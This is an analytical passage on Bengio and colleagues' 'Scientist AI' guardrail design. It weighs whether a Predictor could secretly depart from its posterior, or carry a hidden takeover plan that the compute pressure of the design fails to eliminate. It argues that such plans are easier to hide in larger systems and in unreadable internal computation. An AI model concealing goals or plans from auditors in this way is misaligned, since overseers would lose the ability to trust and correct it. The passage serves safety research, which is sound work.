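They also consider a posterior that attributes the data to a hidden malicious agent. An honest Predictor that gave this explanation significant weight would predict harm from the agent, which would make the guardrail more cautious. The remaining danger is a Predictor that departs from the posterior while offering harmless explanations.

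An objection from outside LawZero, raised in *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, is that the best predictor of the data is likely to be a consequentialist, because consequentialists are more general than collections of heuristics. A consequentialist here is a system that chooses its outputs for their results. The counterargument in the same discussion is that developers fit predictors to past observations and then extrapolate, so they don't start with an agent that has to be contained.

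Training a model to fit past data doesn't reward it for changing the future, but it may favour general search methods, which can serve many goals. A metalevel policy is one such method, and a predictor could use it without having any goal beyond producing its answers.

A further objection is that the system might hold information that it can't or doesn't put into words. Researchers call the task of getting a model to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge". The design addresses part of this problem by making the Explainer write its intermediate statements in ordinary language and making the Predictor's answers depend on them. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could still contain beliefs that have no verbal form.

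Bengio argues that safety doesn't require a full solution. With enough data and computing, he expects a Predictor to be right when it confidently labels a statement true or false, though it may return "unknown" for statements it could have worked out. Future harm is rarely certain either way, so the guardrail can check whether the probability of harm is below a limit, a question with a definite answer under the posterior. If the system lacks an answer, the scaffold can refuse to act, so missing knowledge makes the system less useful but is tolerable. The argument doesn't cover a finite system that is confidently wrong, and Bengio says he can't completely rule out that the meanings of the system's statements drift from ordinary usage.

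### Does scarce computing prevent planning?

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues gave two more reasons to doubt that a hidden planner would survive in Scientist AI. First, a theory of the world that also contains instructions for an agent takes longer to write down, and the prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Second, the network that draws conclusions from these theories is always short of computing power, so using any of it on a long-term plan to take over would make the network's predictions worse somewhere else.

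The second part of this argument shows that a hidden plan makes the system's estimates less accurate, but the loss may be small, and it shrinks as the system grows. If the plan in the sampling example uses up one of 100 samples, the typical error rises by about 0.0001. If it uses up one of 10,000, the error rises by about 0.0000001, a thousandth as much. A plan of fixed size is therefore easier to hide in a larger system, where it would also be most dangerous.

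When computation is scarce, a system also benefits from planning which computations to run and when to stop, as the learned metalevel policies showed. Language models seem to learn something similar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats each piece of a model's written reasoning as one step in a Markov decision process, and efficient reasoning as learning when to stop. On this account, models trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks implicitly learn what to think about and for how long.

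The 2025 proposal gives the system extra time on hard questions and trains it to find short explanations that help. The pressure that discourages planning a takeover therefore also encourages planning the next computation. Both kinds of planning can use the same machinery, because both require predicting the results of a step, looking several steps ahead and comparing the alternatives. If a system already has that machinery for managing its computing, a hidden aim requires only the extra description that points the search at a different goal, and the time to run that search.

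The design makes such reuse harder by keeping the Explainer's planning in written statements and by giving the Predictor no memory from one question to the next. The system would have to restart any long-term plan with every question, using only what it can infer about its situation from that question. But the Predictor's network also computes many steps before it returns a probability, and those steps aren't in a language an auditor can read.
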